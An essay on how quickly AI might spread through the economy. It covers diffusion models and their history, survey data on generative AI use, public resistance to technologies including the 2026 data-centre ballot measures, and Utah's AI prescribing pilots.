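Many mathematicians think that a correct answer is not enough. Buzzard argues that human understanding also matters, and that AI is sometimes very poor at providing it. Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, has warned that publishing discoveries in bulk without context and explanation could harm the field. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with about 20 mathematicians in July. Even those who thought AI might eventually do every mathematical task better than people said that mathematics would still not be "solved", because solving open problems is only part of its purpose.

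Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, for example. In March, Tao said that they prized such problems partly because a solution seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. If nobody can extract those ideas from 17 million lines of code, mathematicians are now certain that the hypothesis is true but haven't learned what they most hoped to.

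People already rely on a great deal that they don't understand. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and even before AI, some proofs were so specialised that hardly anyone could follow them. One survey respondent was fairly relaxed about AI because they mainly wanted to learn the answers and didn't mind how those were found.

The usual reply is that someone did understand each of those older theorems. Another respondent pointed out that mathematicians could usually find someone who had worked through a proof and learn from them by talking. No such person exists yet for Alpöge's proof. This seems to be a real change that matters for safety as well as education. An engineer who understands a bridge design may notice that the specification is wrong for the site, which checking the design against that specification would not reveal.

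Human understanding has much less effect on speed. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in a library, a machine can use the theorem in its next proof before any human understands it. Lack of understanding delays the next step only if a person has to take that step, as with the survey respondent whose project stalled. Mathematics can therefore advance faster than mathematicians can follow.

People may catch up in places. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as expecting others to simplify the proof massively, probably very soon. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. Simpler proofs and workshops would let people rejoin the work, but AI systems could continue it without waiting for people to catch up.

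### Where people still have to read

In mathematics, reading no longer limits how fast people can establish that a theorem is true if it has a formal proof and experts have vetted the statement. People still have to read proofs written in ordinary prose, which included the proofs of more than half of the main results in OpenAI's release. In software, reading limits the speed of work where a company requires a person to approve every change, or where nobody can specify exactly what the program should do.

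Experimental results are harder to check by machine than proofs. Lean can't verify that a researcher ran the experiment or measured the right thing, so somebody has to examine the methods and perhaps repeat the work. But if an experiment takes six months and its report takes a day to study, even instant reading would shorten the total time by less than 1%.

Reading speed also limits how fast work can go when a particular person, such as a judge or an examiner, has to answer for a decision. A machine could summarise a 2,000-page case file in minutes, but a judge who must read all of it would need about 42 hours, at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute.

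## How long new technologies take to spread

Most new technologies change output only when firms and households adopt them, and adoption often takes years even when the technology is plainly better than what they already have. A theorem is an exception, since any mathematician can use it the same day a computer checks its proof.

### The S-shaped curve

Suppose that farmers learn about a new seed mainly from other farmers who plant it. Few switch at first, because there are few users to learn from. The pace then picks up, and it slows again when hardly anyone is left to convert. If s is the share of farmers who use the seed, the simplest equation for this is the logistic one:

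ds/dt = bs(1 − s)

The ratio of users to non-users, s/(1 − s), grows at a constant rate b, so the share of users, s, takes about 4.4/b years to go from 10% to 90%.

The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve famous in 1957 with a study of hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. For each state, he estimated when adoption began, how steep the curve was and where it levelled off. In Iowa the steepness, b, was about 1, so adoption rose from 10% to 90% of its final level in little more than four years. Southern states started about a decade later and adopted the seed more slowly.

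Griliches explained both differences by profit. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for each region, and they began where they could sell the most seed. Farmers then switched faster where the hybrid added more to the value of an acre. So b varies with profit rather than being fixed by human nature, and a technology that pays much better than hybrid corn should spread faster. Still, many farmers first tried the seed on a small plot, which takes a whole season, whereas someone can try out a computer program in an afternoon.

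The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962, described the stages each adopter goes through. A person hears of the new technology, forms an opinion, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use and then looks for signs that the decision was right. Rogers also grouped adopters by how early they adopt. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the next 34% are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. These percentages come from dividing a bell curve at set distances from its middle, so they define the groups but can't predict how long any group will take to adopt.

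In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, added people who buy without waiting for others:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The parameter p measures how readily people buy on their own, for example after seeing an advertisement, and q measures how strongly existing buyers influence the rest. Typical values for consumer products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The table compares a product with these values to one whose p is ten times as high, perhaps because everyone can get it on the day it comes out.

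| Years after launch | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.30, q = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 56% |
| 5 | 33% | 93% |
| 10 | 81% | 99.7% |

A very fast start may not lead to a fast finish, because the most curious people buy first. The model misses this because it gives everyone the same p. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point about ChatGPT in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took about a year to reach 200 million. Growth later sped up again, and OpenAI's study of its users counted about 700 million a week by July 2025. Neither column of the table shows this pattern, because the Bass model assumes a fixed product and market, and ChatGPT kept improving.

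### Arrival, share of users and intensity of use

"This technology took forty years to spread" can refer to any of three measures. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place, such as the years from the invention of the telephone until a country got its first line. The share of users, which the curves above show, would be the share of households with a phone. Intensity of use is how much users do with the technology, such as the number of calls those households make.

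*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline calls, relative to the size of the economy, for six countries from the United States to Burkina Faso. The lines look roughly like copies of a single curve, moved sideways and up or down. A shift to the right means the telephone arrived later, and a downward shift means people use it less.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the best-known estimate of how long new technologies take to reach a country. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. (The 2008 draft had 47.) Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

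This average covers poor countries as well as rich ones, so it is an unreliable guide to how long the leading economies take, and a takeoff could begin in one of those. Some of the shortening could also come from when the data end, since a series that stops in 2000 can't show a 45-year lag for something invented in 1980. But other evidence also suggests that diffusion has sped up. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in how much they use a typical technology have shrunk by about 4% a year, which would halve them in 17 years. The gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

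Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. They calculate that the two trends together explain most of the income gap that has opened between rich and poor countries since 1820. In their model, intensity depends on obstacles specific to each country and technology, such as policies that distort an industry's costs or barriers that make adoption expensive. A single importer can bring the first tractor into a country, but heavy use requires thousands of farms that can afford tractors, fuel and repairs. The report behind *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention* finds that the gap in intensity has recently begun to narrow.

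Comin and colleagues found that technologies did not follow a logistic S-curve when measured by intensity, meaning how much each technology is used. The share of people who have a telephone can't exceed 100%, but the number of calls per telephone can keep rising. A technology's effect on output can therefore keep growing long after everyone has it, or stay small if they rarely use it.

### Why factories waited forty years for the electric motor

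Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, and practical electric motors existed within a few years. Yet in 1899, according to the software company Cutover, electricity supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Factory productivity didn't surge until around 1920, when motors supplied about half of that power.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine. The first firms to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

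The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light and spread out on one floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. These gains required firms to redesign the building and the jobs in it, and owners of old factories that still ran well had little reason to do that until the buildings wore out. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s to electric motors.

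New factories replace old ones sooner when the economy grows faster. Suppose 2.5% of all factories wear out each year. If an industry grows by 3% a year, factories built after an invention make up half of the total after about 12.6 years. If it grows by 30% a year, this takes a little over two years, because the industry builds many more new factories. Old factories could therefore slow the start of a takeoff, but they would hardly slow one that was already under way.

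Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. For example, if a firm with 100 workers producing 100 units moves ten of them to redesigning the work for two years, measured output falls to 90. The firm has created a better way of working, which is valuable, but the accounts don't record it as output. When output later rises to 120, the accounts overstate productivity because they don't count the redesign as an input either. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, forming a J-shaped curve.

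After adjusting for such hidden investment in computers and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level. Their argument also means that weak productivity figures in a technology's early years prove little about its eventual effect, because the figures can look the same whether firms are still installing the technology or it will never achieve much.

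### How far AI has spread

AI's adoption lag, measured from the first products, is close to zero. A company can add a new model to a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already have, and they can use it within minutes. The 45-year average lag does not apply to a technology distributed this way.

The fullest American record of who uses generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) is a survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run since August 2024. The share who use it rose from 45% to 62% by May 2026, they report in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their figures for weekly use and working hours. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) summarises a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees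 that measured daily use.

| Measure, United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all, May 2026 | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs, spring 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week, spring 2026 | 39% |
| Workers who use AI daily, early 2026 | 13% |
| Work hours in which people use it, spring 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves, spring 2026 | 2.2% |

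Someone can make AI's spread sound fast by quoting the top of the table, or slow by quoting the bottom.

The share of workers who use AI for their jobs is still rising quickly. It went from 35.1% in spring 2025 to 45.2% a year later, according to the quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). If the share follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, its growth rate (b) is 0.42 per year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in early 2032, and going from 10% to 90% would take about ten years, more than twice as long as Iowa's farmers took with hybrid corn.

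The intensity of use has grown much less than the number of users. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, weekly users rose from 28.2% to 39.2% of workers, and the share of work hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. These figures imply that hours of use per weekly user rose by only about a tenth. Time saved per weekly user stayed at about 5.6% of working time, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week. Most of the growth therefore came from new users. Experienced users may still have increased their use, if newcomers who use AI lightly pulled the average down.

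The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) suggests savings of a similar size. Of the recent users surveyed, 31% estimated that AI had saved them one to two hours, a quarter estimated less than one hour, and 15% estimated three to four.

The task figures show why the hours are so few. Bick, Blandin and Deming showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by over half of the workers asked about them, and no task by more than 70%. Workers in the same job use AI for different tasks, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience explains more: people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This fits the old view that people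 have to learn a technology one use at a time.

How well AI suits a job is an imperfect guide to whether workers use it. Common measures of suitability predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about double the predicted share.

Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI depend on how surveys weight firms of different sizes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Another survey in the note implies 78% when firms are weighted by number of employees. According to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms but have only 26.6% of the workers. The 18% figure therefore mostly describes small businesses, while the 78% figure mostly describes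 large ones, which have adopted AI sooner.

AI companies' records cover other countries and don't depend on people's memories. In OpenAI's 2025 study, more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Much of the fastest adoption on record has therefore been for private use, which adds little to measured output.

### Which records AI broke

Counting use at home and at work together, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. About two years after the first mass-market product, 45% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet at the same stage. The personal computer had reached 20% after three years, the earliest point researchers could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

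Generative AI's lead is smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* describes its adoption as similar to the personal computer's, with 28% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using PCs after three. An earlier draft by Bick, Blandin and Deming said that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), says it spread faster. The Decoder notes that the comparison is difficult because PCs and early internet connections cost more and needed more equipment. In 1984 a firm had to decide to spend thousands of dollars on a PC, while a worker can now open a free chatbot with little thought.

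Pay and output show no sign yet of changing at record speed. AI does often help individual workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. But when Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed jobs with official pay records, they could rule out average effects of more than about 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Federal Reserve found that gains in output per worker varied by industry and were likely to grow during the year.

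The survey figures imply a limit on what this kind of use can achieve. AI now saves 2.2 hours for every 6.3 hours in which people use it. If people used it in every hour of work at the same rate of saving, 100 hours of work would produce what used to take about 135. That is about one year's growth at the explosive rate of 30%. The estimate is too high if people have started with the easiest tasks, and too low if the tools keep improving. It also leaves out the work that AI agents do alone, which would make up most of the work in a fast takeoff, because the survey covers only people's hours.

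### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that people and organisations will determine how fast AI spreads. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and professional norms adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A model that is usually right may still be too unreliable to sell. Individuals have to learn by doing, and nobody can reorganise a hospital or amend a law alone. In slides for a talk on the essay,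 Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the historical example of the last stage.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about the difference between having a tool and using it. In the American Medical Association's survey, most doctors used AI in 2024, but that included dictation software. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that faster work always helps. Earlier technology has already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up, and the rest is often slow because of regulation or lack of agreement. American air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law, if both sides use AI to write longer arguments, the case takes as long as before.

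*Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from real use, as it did with self-driving cars, which took decades. If they are right, slow adoption also slows invention, but it doesn't if AI can improve mainly through work inside the laboratory. This disagreement matters more than any figure for how many office workers use chatbots.

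They have become more open on this point. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but admitted that such AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it.

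Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the main claim in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will, even though they expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed. They now also treat bottlenecks as something to work on. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, the next step is to find out whether computer simulations or different rules could make trials faster.

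This makes the position more useful but a weaker forecast of slowness. If institutions can remove their own bottlenecks, the historical delays show what happened when few people tried. The paper does offer evidence that machines still need people in research. It describes a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and those on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the paper's first test.

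Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt. The same is true of anyone else who can act alone.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

Critics of the comparison with electricity have three main replies. The first is that AI spreads over existing networks, so nobody has to string wires or buy a new machine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but argue that it removes just one of many steps and has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They think the existing networks also explain why AI feels so sudden. People who started using the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell, whereas people now have to decide whether to use each new AI ability as soon as they hear of it.

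Central delivery can sometimes speed adoption more than they allow, as one of their own examples shows. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to select the right kind of model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed the need for users to learn which model to choose. Makers of electric motors could not have made such a change for all their customers at once.

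The second reply is that AI can help install itself. An AI system can read a firm's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases and teach the staff, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory around it. People still do much of this work. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to help the tractor maker John Deere and its farmers use OpenAI's models. But installing AI is skilled office work, the kind AI is taking over fastest.

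The steps that AI cannot speed up limit the total gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a reorganisation takes three years, two for planning and software and one for training, negotiation and official approval. If AI did the planning and software instantly, the reorganisation would still take a year. At that threefold speed, electricity's forty-year spread would have taken about thirteen years. To do much better, AI would have to shorten the human part as well, perhaps by fitting into existing jobs with little reorganisation. A system that reads email, joins calls and uses the same programs as a remote employee might need no more preparation than a new recruit.

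According to the third reply, old firms don't have to change, because new ones can replace them. A firm that starts with AI has no old layout to rebuild and no staff to retrain. Suppose such firms have 1% of an industry's sales, and their sales double every year relative to those of the old firms. They would pass 50% of sales after 6.6 years and 90% after 9.8. This would be fast by historical standards but far too slow for a takeoff that lasts weeks. So far the surveys show large, established employers adopting AI first, but they count firms that have bought AI tools and can't identify firms designed around AI.

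New firms would spread fastest in fields such as software, where they need only customers and computers. A new hospital or bank needs a licence and public trust, and governments or professions may deliberately withhold either.

AI research depends less on diffusion than any other field, because a few companies do most of it and are the first to use their own models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while American workers use AI for about one work hour in sixteen. Slow adoption elsewhere could reduce these companies' revenue, and so their budget for chips, but it would not stop them from using each new model to help build the next one.

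## When people refuse or block a technology

Ordinary delays in adopting a technology tend to shrink as it improves, while opposition to it can grow. If a new seed is more profitable, farmers who haven't got round to trying it will probably plant it sooner, as Griliches found with hybrid corn. Farmers who want the seed outlawed also leave it unplanted, but higher profits may only make them campaign harder, because a seed that spreads faster threatens more people sooner.

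People who refuse a technology give up only their own use of it, while people who block it stop others from using it, usually through a law, a licensing rule or a strike. A patient who insists on a human doctor doesn't delay anyone else's treatment, but a law that only doctors may prescribe applies to every patient.

### Why people resist

The most obvious reason people resist a technology is that it threatens their income. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that a new technique may make society richer and still destroy the value of some people's skills or equipment. The losers can't win in the market, so they turn to guilds, courts and governments. Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that whether they succeed depends on who holds political power. Before the industrial revolution, rulers often sided with craftsmen because they feared unrest. British governments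 later sided with the factory owners, who had gained influence and whose exports helped the country compete. The workers had good reason to be angry, since by the economic historian Robert Allen's estimates, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma found that people who oppose a new technology mostly do so because they expect to lose something, and seldom because it is new. They may fear losing income, their way of life or their say over what they eat. Moral objections and distrust are often sincere, and an industry under threat can also use them. American dairy farmers attacked margarine as unhealthy and fraudulent while lobbying for the federal tax that Congress imposed in 1886. Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967.

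Safety rules and licences exist because buyers can't easily judge a drug or a surgeon. They also protect the incomes of people who already hold a licence. So when a profession objects to a machine, it is hard to tell how much of the objection is about safety. Some people want a human to teach their children or look after their parents, but that preference gives them no reason to block a robot factory.

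### Power looms, modified crops and nuclear power

English textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. Parliament made the offence punishable by death the next year, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop them. In 1826 rioters in Lancashire destroyed about 1,000 power looms in a few days. Yet the number of power looms in Britain grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 in 1833, or 19% a year. At that rate, the 1826 riots set the industry back roughly two months.

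Opponents of genetically modified crops did much better, at least in Europe, but they didn't prevent rapid growth elsewhere. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, on well under 100,000 hectares. Europe does import modified soya to feed its livestock. Farmers elsewhere began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and the worldwide area rose from 1.7 million hectares that year to 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops. That is about 20% a year, slightly faster than the power loom spread.

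Nuclear power met resistance in more places. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters chose not to open a finished reactor. Italy shut its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany shut its last in April 2023. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. Public opposition was only part of the cause. Reactors also became very expensive, partly because of stricter safety rules. In France, where the government pushed the technology through, nuclear power's share of electricity rose from under 10% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990.

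A reactor gives opponents a clear target because it is large, stays in one place and needs a permit. Seeds are harder to stop once farmers in many countries want them. AI software is also hard to stop because anyone can reach it over the internet, but it runs in data centres that opponents can target because they need land, water and power lines.

### "Resistive terms" and "social shear"

In the 1998 debate over Vinge's singularity, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford argued that resistance could prevent a takeoff. He said that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. A resistive term is the part of an equation that opposes change, as friction opposes motion. Benford expected some of the resistance to come from breakdowns and some from "outraged humanity". A small group that raced ahead would still have to protect its physical needs from everyone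 else.

Benford's term for resistance removes the singularity only if resistance eventually grows faster than the forces behind the takeoff. Suppose that without resistance output would grow at 3x% a year, where x is output relative to today's. This gives a singularity in 33 years. If resistance always subtracts one percentage point, so that the rate is (3x − 1)%, the singularity still arrives, but after 41 years. If resistance grows with the square of output, the rate is (3x − x²)%, which never exceeds 2.25% and falls to zero once output has tripled.

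In the same debate, Finney imagined a "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and a third group tries to hold society together. Shear is the strain in a material whose layers slide past each other, and Finney remarked that it often ends catastrophically. Resistance can delay a change and make it larger when it comes. If a country bans a technology for ten years while it improves elsewhere by 30% a year, the version that arrives when the ban ends is about 14 times better than the one the country refused.

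The most ambitious claim, made by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), is that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone intending it. His examples are AIDS, overpopulation and deaths in car accidents. He also suggests that the environmentalists who fought nuclear energy in the 1980s may have been reacting to how fast it was growing.

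Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose book Modis was attacking, replied that none of these is an information technology. A bigger problem is that car deaths and AIDS are harms that nobody makes money from increasing, whereas a profitable technology has owners and customers who will defend it. Nuclear power is a better example, but Modis gives no way to tell in advance how much growth society will tolerate. His forecasting record is mixed. He wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing "for the time being", and it has more than doubled since. An earlier post, *there will be no singularity extended* (Modis, 2011), ruled out runaway exponential trends before the middle of the century, which can't be confirmed until then.

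### Opposition to AI

In a Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Among Republicans, 50% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as are 51% of Democrats, and 63% of Americans expect AI to reduce employment (GZERO Media, 2026, *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*). But well over half of American adults under 65 use generative AI, which means many people who worry about AI haven't refused to use it.

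Public dislike has turned into blocking in the case of data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed having one built in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Most of the stated reasons would apply to any large, noisy facility that uses a lot of water, and a company can address some of them by paying for its own power or building somewhere else.

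On 3 November 2026 voters approved 44 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The industry won in one small town in North Dakota. Ohio alone passed 21 measures. Eleven of those were outright bans, which won about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Terms varied widely elsewhere. A Maine measure imposed a 180-day pause. A Kansas measure bans centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and the ban lasts ten years unless voters reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

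These votes will take time to affect computing power. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, and those that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A statewide ban on centres above 25 megawatts would matter more. Its backers had collected about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need over 459,000 valid ones, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

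A local ban also leaves companies free to build abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points to a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia and to Elon Musk's renewed talk of data centres in space. However, the institute opposes a national ban, and Google probably began preparing a project of that size long before the vote.

It is less clear how much AI mattered in the elections for Congress, which the Democrats won. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and the figure doesn't show which way either issue moved voters. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his Senate campaign and beat the Republican incumbent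 by 50% to 45%. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

The same article, citing The Intercept, reports that the two biggest AI campaign-funding networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then largely stopped once they saw how the public felt. In Frey's history, factory owners could rely on the state to protect their machines. AI companies have the president's support, but so far their money hasn't won over the towns where they want to build.

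### How a rule becomes a timetable

American laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, which, read literally, excludes AI. Utah has found a way to allow it in stages. The state's AI office and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to suspend certain rules for one company for a limited time. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there for $4 each, from a list of about 190 medicines.

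Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the stages of review. Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. The length of the first two stages depends on how many patients make requests, so faster chips would not shorten them. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month. If these were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, the first stage would take almost ten months and the second more than three years.

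In July doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In the first five months they agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI proposed, and for the rest they wanted more information, such as lab results (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026)).

In October a second company, Nolla Health, began letting AI write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The pilot lasts a year, and the state can renew it for two more. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*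 (2026) explains that, to move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and pass to a doctor every case the rules require. Doctronic's 91% would not have met the 95% requirement.

These patient numbers are too small to detect rare harms reliably. If a system seriously injured one patient in 1,000, a trial of 500 patients would have only a 39% chance of including one such injury. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 patients, the same number of cases as with software tests, but regulators have to wait for people to fall ill, take the medicine and report what happened.

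Opposition changed these terms without stopping the programme. Utah's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic and asked the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every decision. The state did drop two medicines from the list. Nolla then met the board before launching, and now has a doctor chosen by the board overseeing its reviews. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) treats the doctors as an obstacle to cheap care. They may be protecting their trade, but the board's chair makes a fair point that a patient's condition has often changed by the time a renewal is due.

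Other states have to make their own decisions. Doctronic's founders were already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. One-year trials in all fifty states would take a year if they ran at the same time, but fifty years if each state waited for the one before it to finish.

### Whether resistance caps growth or delays it

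Suppose that people willing to adopt a technology produce 1% of world output and their output grows by 30% each year, while everyone else refuses the technology and their output grows by 2% each year.

| Year | Adopters' share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 28% | 9.8% |
| 19 | 50% | 16% |
| 25 | 81% | 25% |
| 30 | 94% | 28% |

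After about 19 years, or about 16 with continuous growth rates, the adopters produce half of all output, even though 99% of the economy refused the technology at the start and nobody has switched groups. For the first ten years, the refusal looks like a cap on growth. If the adopters start with 0.1% of the economy instead of 1%, they reach half less than ten years later.

Defections by refusers would shorten the delay much more than a larger initial group of adopters would. If 5% of the refusers' output moved to the adopters' side each year, perhaps because people envied their richer neighbours, the adopters would produce half of all output in under seven years.

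The result depends on adopters being free to continue, which a worldwide ban would prevent. Mokyr's history suggests that such bans are hard to sustain, because rival states gain by welcoming what their neighbours forbid. Countries have managed at least one, phasing out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but industry had affordable substitutes for those chemicals. A country that gave up machine labour would also lose the growth it brings. However, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so enforcing a ban on AI would mean monitoring fewer producers than enforcing a ban on seeds.

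Refusal could also limit the takeoff, rather than just delay it, if the adopters depend on the refusers. Suppose the adopters need outside land, minerals or other supplies worth a tenth of their own output, and can't replace them. If the refusers will sell only 2% of what they produce, the adopters' output can never exceed a fifth of the refusers'. The adopters reach that limit after about twelve years and then grow by only 2% a year, like the refusers. Total growth never exceeds 6.7% a year. If the refusers will sell 20%, the adopters don't reach their limit until year 22, when total output is already growing by about 21% a year. The same reasoning applies if the adopters depend on the refusers for customers or building permits. The adopters can offer more as they grow richer, so the limit lasts only while the refusers keep turning down rising offers.

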